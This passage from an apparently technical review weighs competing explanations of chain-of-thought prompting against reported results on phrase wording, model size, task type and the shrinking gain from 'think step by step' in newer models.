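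Raw frequency matters much less. Of the 148,607 written chains of thought in the unedited text, 82.5% opened with "Okay", 6.2% opened with "Alright", and just 13 chains opened with "Hmm". Yet all three words raised accuracy from about 14% to between 30% and 32%. "Hmm" might have worked because it is still far more common in reasoning than elsewhere, or because the model treats it like the other two words. If the model does treat them alike, a test would have to count similar phrases as well as exact matches.

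The surrounding text matters too. In SmolLM3, a similar edit cut accuracy after "Okay" to 2.4% when the word followed a paragraph break, but accuracy was still 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens a reasoning section.

A count made today would also be hard to interpret, because researchers have copied the famous phrases into training data. The phrases used to generate training examples in *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs* (2024) include six of the nine instructive phrases that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022. A phrase might therefore be common before worked solutions today because it did well in those tests.

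### Model size and the appearance of a sudden jump

The views also make different predictions about model size. If steps help by getting around a limit on the number of layers, small models should need them most, since they usually have fewer layers. If models copy the form of solutions, small models should write steps that look like a solution but don't make sense. The later-training view predicts that the model size needed for step-by-step reasoning will fall as developers train small models on more worked solutions. The kind-of-text view and the idea of an internal state don't predict any particular size threshold.

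In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that worked examples of step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy only in large models, and Kojima and colleagues found the same pattern for an instruction to reason step by step, without examples. Without steps, accuracy barely rose with model size, but with them it rose sharply in the largest models. This contradicts the simplest prediction from the number of layers. It fits the imitation view better, because small models wrote fluent chains of reasoning but were no more accurate for it.

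Researchers then disagreed about whether the jump was real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed chain of thought among the abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, and that the smaller models' results don't predict. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. If a score gives credit only when the whole answer is right, a steady improvement can look like a sudden one.

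Suppose a chain of thought takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The model's accuracy is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Two-step problem | Ten-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% |

A modest rise in per-step accuracy p, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises accuracy on ten-step problems more than fivefold. The calculation also explains why writing steps can harm a weak model. If the model gets 10% of ten-step problems right by answering directly, writing steps raises its accuracy only when p is above about 0.79, and lowers it when p is below that.

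This argument is convincing, but it doesn't explain why larger models are better at single steps or why they start writing steps. It also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Single skills may also appear suddenly, as they did in the small transformers that switched from memorizing to combining facts. Pan and colleagues report that in large-scale training, such switches happen at different times for different subjects, so the average across subjects could still look smooth. But those experiments follow one model through training and don't compare models of different sizes.

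Recent small models show that the 2022 threshold was not a fixed requirement. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", the models scored between 81.4% and 90.9% on GSM8K, about twice the 2022 score of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers can transfer reasoning from a large model to one with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. In the calculation above, better training can raise p without making the model larger. This supports the later-training view and weakens any explanation that requires a large model.

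Even a small model can have an ability that appears only with the right prompt. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports tests of a Tamil-first model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Three worked examples raised its score on arithmetic word problems from 3 to 11 out of 12. But its total over all 40 questions rose only from 14 to 17, so its score on the other 28 fell from 11 to 6. The numbers are very small, and the developers had not planned to compare types of question, so this is only a hint that the benefit is specific to arithmetic.

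It is now less clear whether larger models gain more from reasoning in steps. Ariel and colleagues compared models of different sizes in eight series, each from a single developer. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series when the comparison was with a request for only the answer, but in only four when the researchers began the answer and cut it short. On BIG-Bench Hard, larger models gained more in six and eight series, respectively. Some of the disagreement about size therefore comes from different definitions of a direct answer.

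### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

The computation view predicts that steps will help with long calculations and do little for problems that take one operation. If models learn to connect steps from ordinary text, the gain should be largest when a question joins things that rarely appear together. Prystawski and colleagues put this strongly, writing that chain of thought is useful "exactly when the training data is structured locally". The imitation view predicts gains wherever worked solutions are plentiful, and the later-training view predicts them on tasks like those in the tuning data, especially mathematics and code. The kind-of-text view predicts that an instruction will start steps on almost any task, but it doesn't predict whether the steps will help.

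The original results fit the computation view better than the imitation view. Kojima and colleagues also tested the instruction on two sets of word problems that don't require several steps. It changed text-davinci-002's accuracy from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set and from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other, while accuracy on the multi-step problems in MultiArith rose by 61 points. Worked solutions to simple word problems are common in textbooks, so a model that gained only by copying them should have improved on all three sets.

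The instruction also raised accuracy from 31.3% to 52.4% at tracking three objects as people swap them. The formal limit on layers doesn't apply to so few objects, so it is not the whole explanation.

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 data sets. Chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign, which is a simple but good indicator of calculation. The result fits the computation view well, but it also fits the later-training and imitation views, because mathematics has many worked solutions as well as many calculations.

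The theory about connections in ordinary text does not easily explain a result on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. These questions resemble the example of the climate in France's capital, yet the median gain from step-by-step reasoning in the tests by Ariel and colleagues was only 0.7 points. Direct answers could run to 64 tokens because some answers are long names. This left room for a short reasoning step, which might explain part of the result.

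*Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports that step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy on picking up statistical patterns without being told the rule, on visual recognition, and on sorting items by patterns that have exceptions. People also do worse on such tasks when they deliberate. The imitation view has a natural explanation, though one that came after the results. A model that learned from human explanations will produce descriptions even of things that people can't describe well.

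Wang, Dong and Lei give a more exact reason why steps can be a disadvantage. In one example, a problem has two steps and two possible states. From the less certain starting state, the first step leads to the right result with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4, a margin of 0.2. But the second step can also reach the right final answer from the wrong intermediate state, so the smallest margin for the final answer is 0.28. Since the number of examples needed depends on the inverse square of the margin, learning the steps takes about twice as many examples as learning the answer directly, if everything else is equal. A recognition task may be similar, with an overall impression more reliable than any single feature. No one has measured these margins on the tasks where steps hurt.

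Step-by-step reasoning also made answers worse when the right response was to withhold judgment. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci models on questions about stereotypes where the unbiased choice was "unknown". In most versions of the test, telling the models to think step by step made them less likely to choose it. This fits the kind-of-text view, since worked solutions normally end in a definite answer.

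Other losses have little to do with reasoning, so a theory of reasoning shouldn't have to predict them. In the spatial tests in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), asking for reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 10.2% to 42.7% at one level of difficulty. But at the hardest level, most of the open models lost between 14 and 27 points, because their reasoning used up the space for the answer, which had to be in a strict data format. One Mistral model's share of validly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

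### How little the instruction now adds

Telling a model to reason step by step should add little if developers have already trained it to do so without being told. The kind-of-text view also predicts this once worked solutions are the usual continuation. If 95% of replies would contain steps anyway, the instruction can raise that share by at most five percentage points.

Pushkin and colleagues compared giving a model only the GSM8K problem with also starting its reply with "Let's think step by step".

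| Model | Problem only | With the phrase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |

Mathstral is a model specialized in mathematics, while Llama is a general one. On a problem the researchers chose to show the difference, Llama began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15, and then argued for 16 again. The phrase may help a model like Llama partly by delaying the answer until after the working.

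*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions to compare "Think step by step" with a request to answer directly. The study asked each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times. The instruction raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning by 4.4% to 13.5%. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 lost 3.3%. Their replies took 20–80% longer.

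Step-by-step reasoning also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has a 78% chance of doing so 25 times in a row, but at 95% accuracy that chance drops to 28%. Occasional mistakes on easy questions can therefore lower this measure sharply, even if average accuracy rises.

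Ariel and colleagues found a simple formula for the shrinking effect. Let w be the share of long replies when a model is asked for only the answer. If long replies are about as accurate as chains of thought, and short ones about as accurate as answers that the researchers cut short, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over answers cut short.

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the gain over answers cut short was 16.0 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points. The formula also worked for many other models on mathematics but failed on HotpotQA, where a long reply may just contain a long name.

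### Predicted, accommodated or unexplained

In the table, "predicted" means a result follows from a view's own assumptions, whether or not anyone said so beforehand. "Accommodated" means the result follows only with an added assumption.

| View | Wording | Size | Task | Shrinking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps make more computation possible | Unexplained | Accommodated, through errors at each step | Gains on calculations predicted, losses accommodated | Unexplained |
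| The instruction indicates a kind of text | Success of "First," predicted, ranking unexplained | Unexplained | Accommodated | Accommodated |
| Ordinary text teaches connections | Unexplained | Unexplained | Small gains on familiar facts predicted, HotpotQA unexplained | Unexplained |
| Later training teaches steps | Narrower range in tuned models predicted, ranking unexplained | Falling threshold predicted | Accommodated | Predicted |
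| Models copy the form of solutions | Success of "First," predicted, ranking unexplained | Fluent nonsense from small models predicted, later progress accommodated | Accommodated | Accommodated |
| The instruction turns on an internal state | Accommodated | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained |

The later-training view best predicts the effects of model size and the shrinking effect of the instruction, but it has an advantage because both followed changes in how developers trained their models. The computation view best predicts how the effect varies by task. It is weaker at predicting the effects of wording, which is unsurprising because it was not meant to explain how the steps begin.

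None of the views predicts how the instructive phrases rank in effectiveness. The kind-of-text view could do so if researchers counted the phrases, and similar ones, in a model's training text before testing them. They could already do this for OLMo-3, whose training data are public.
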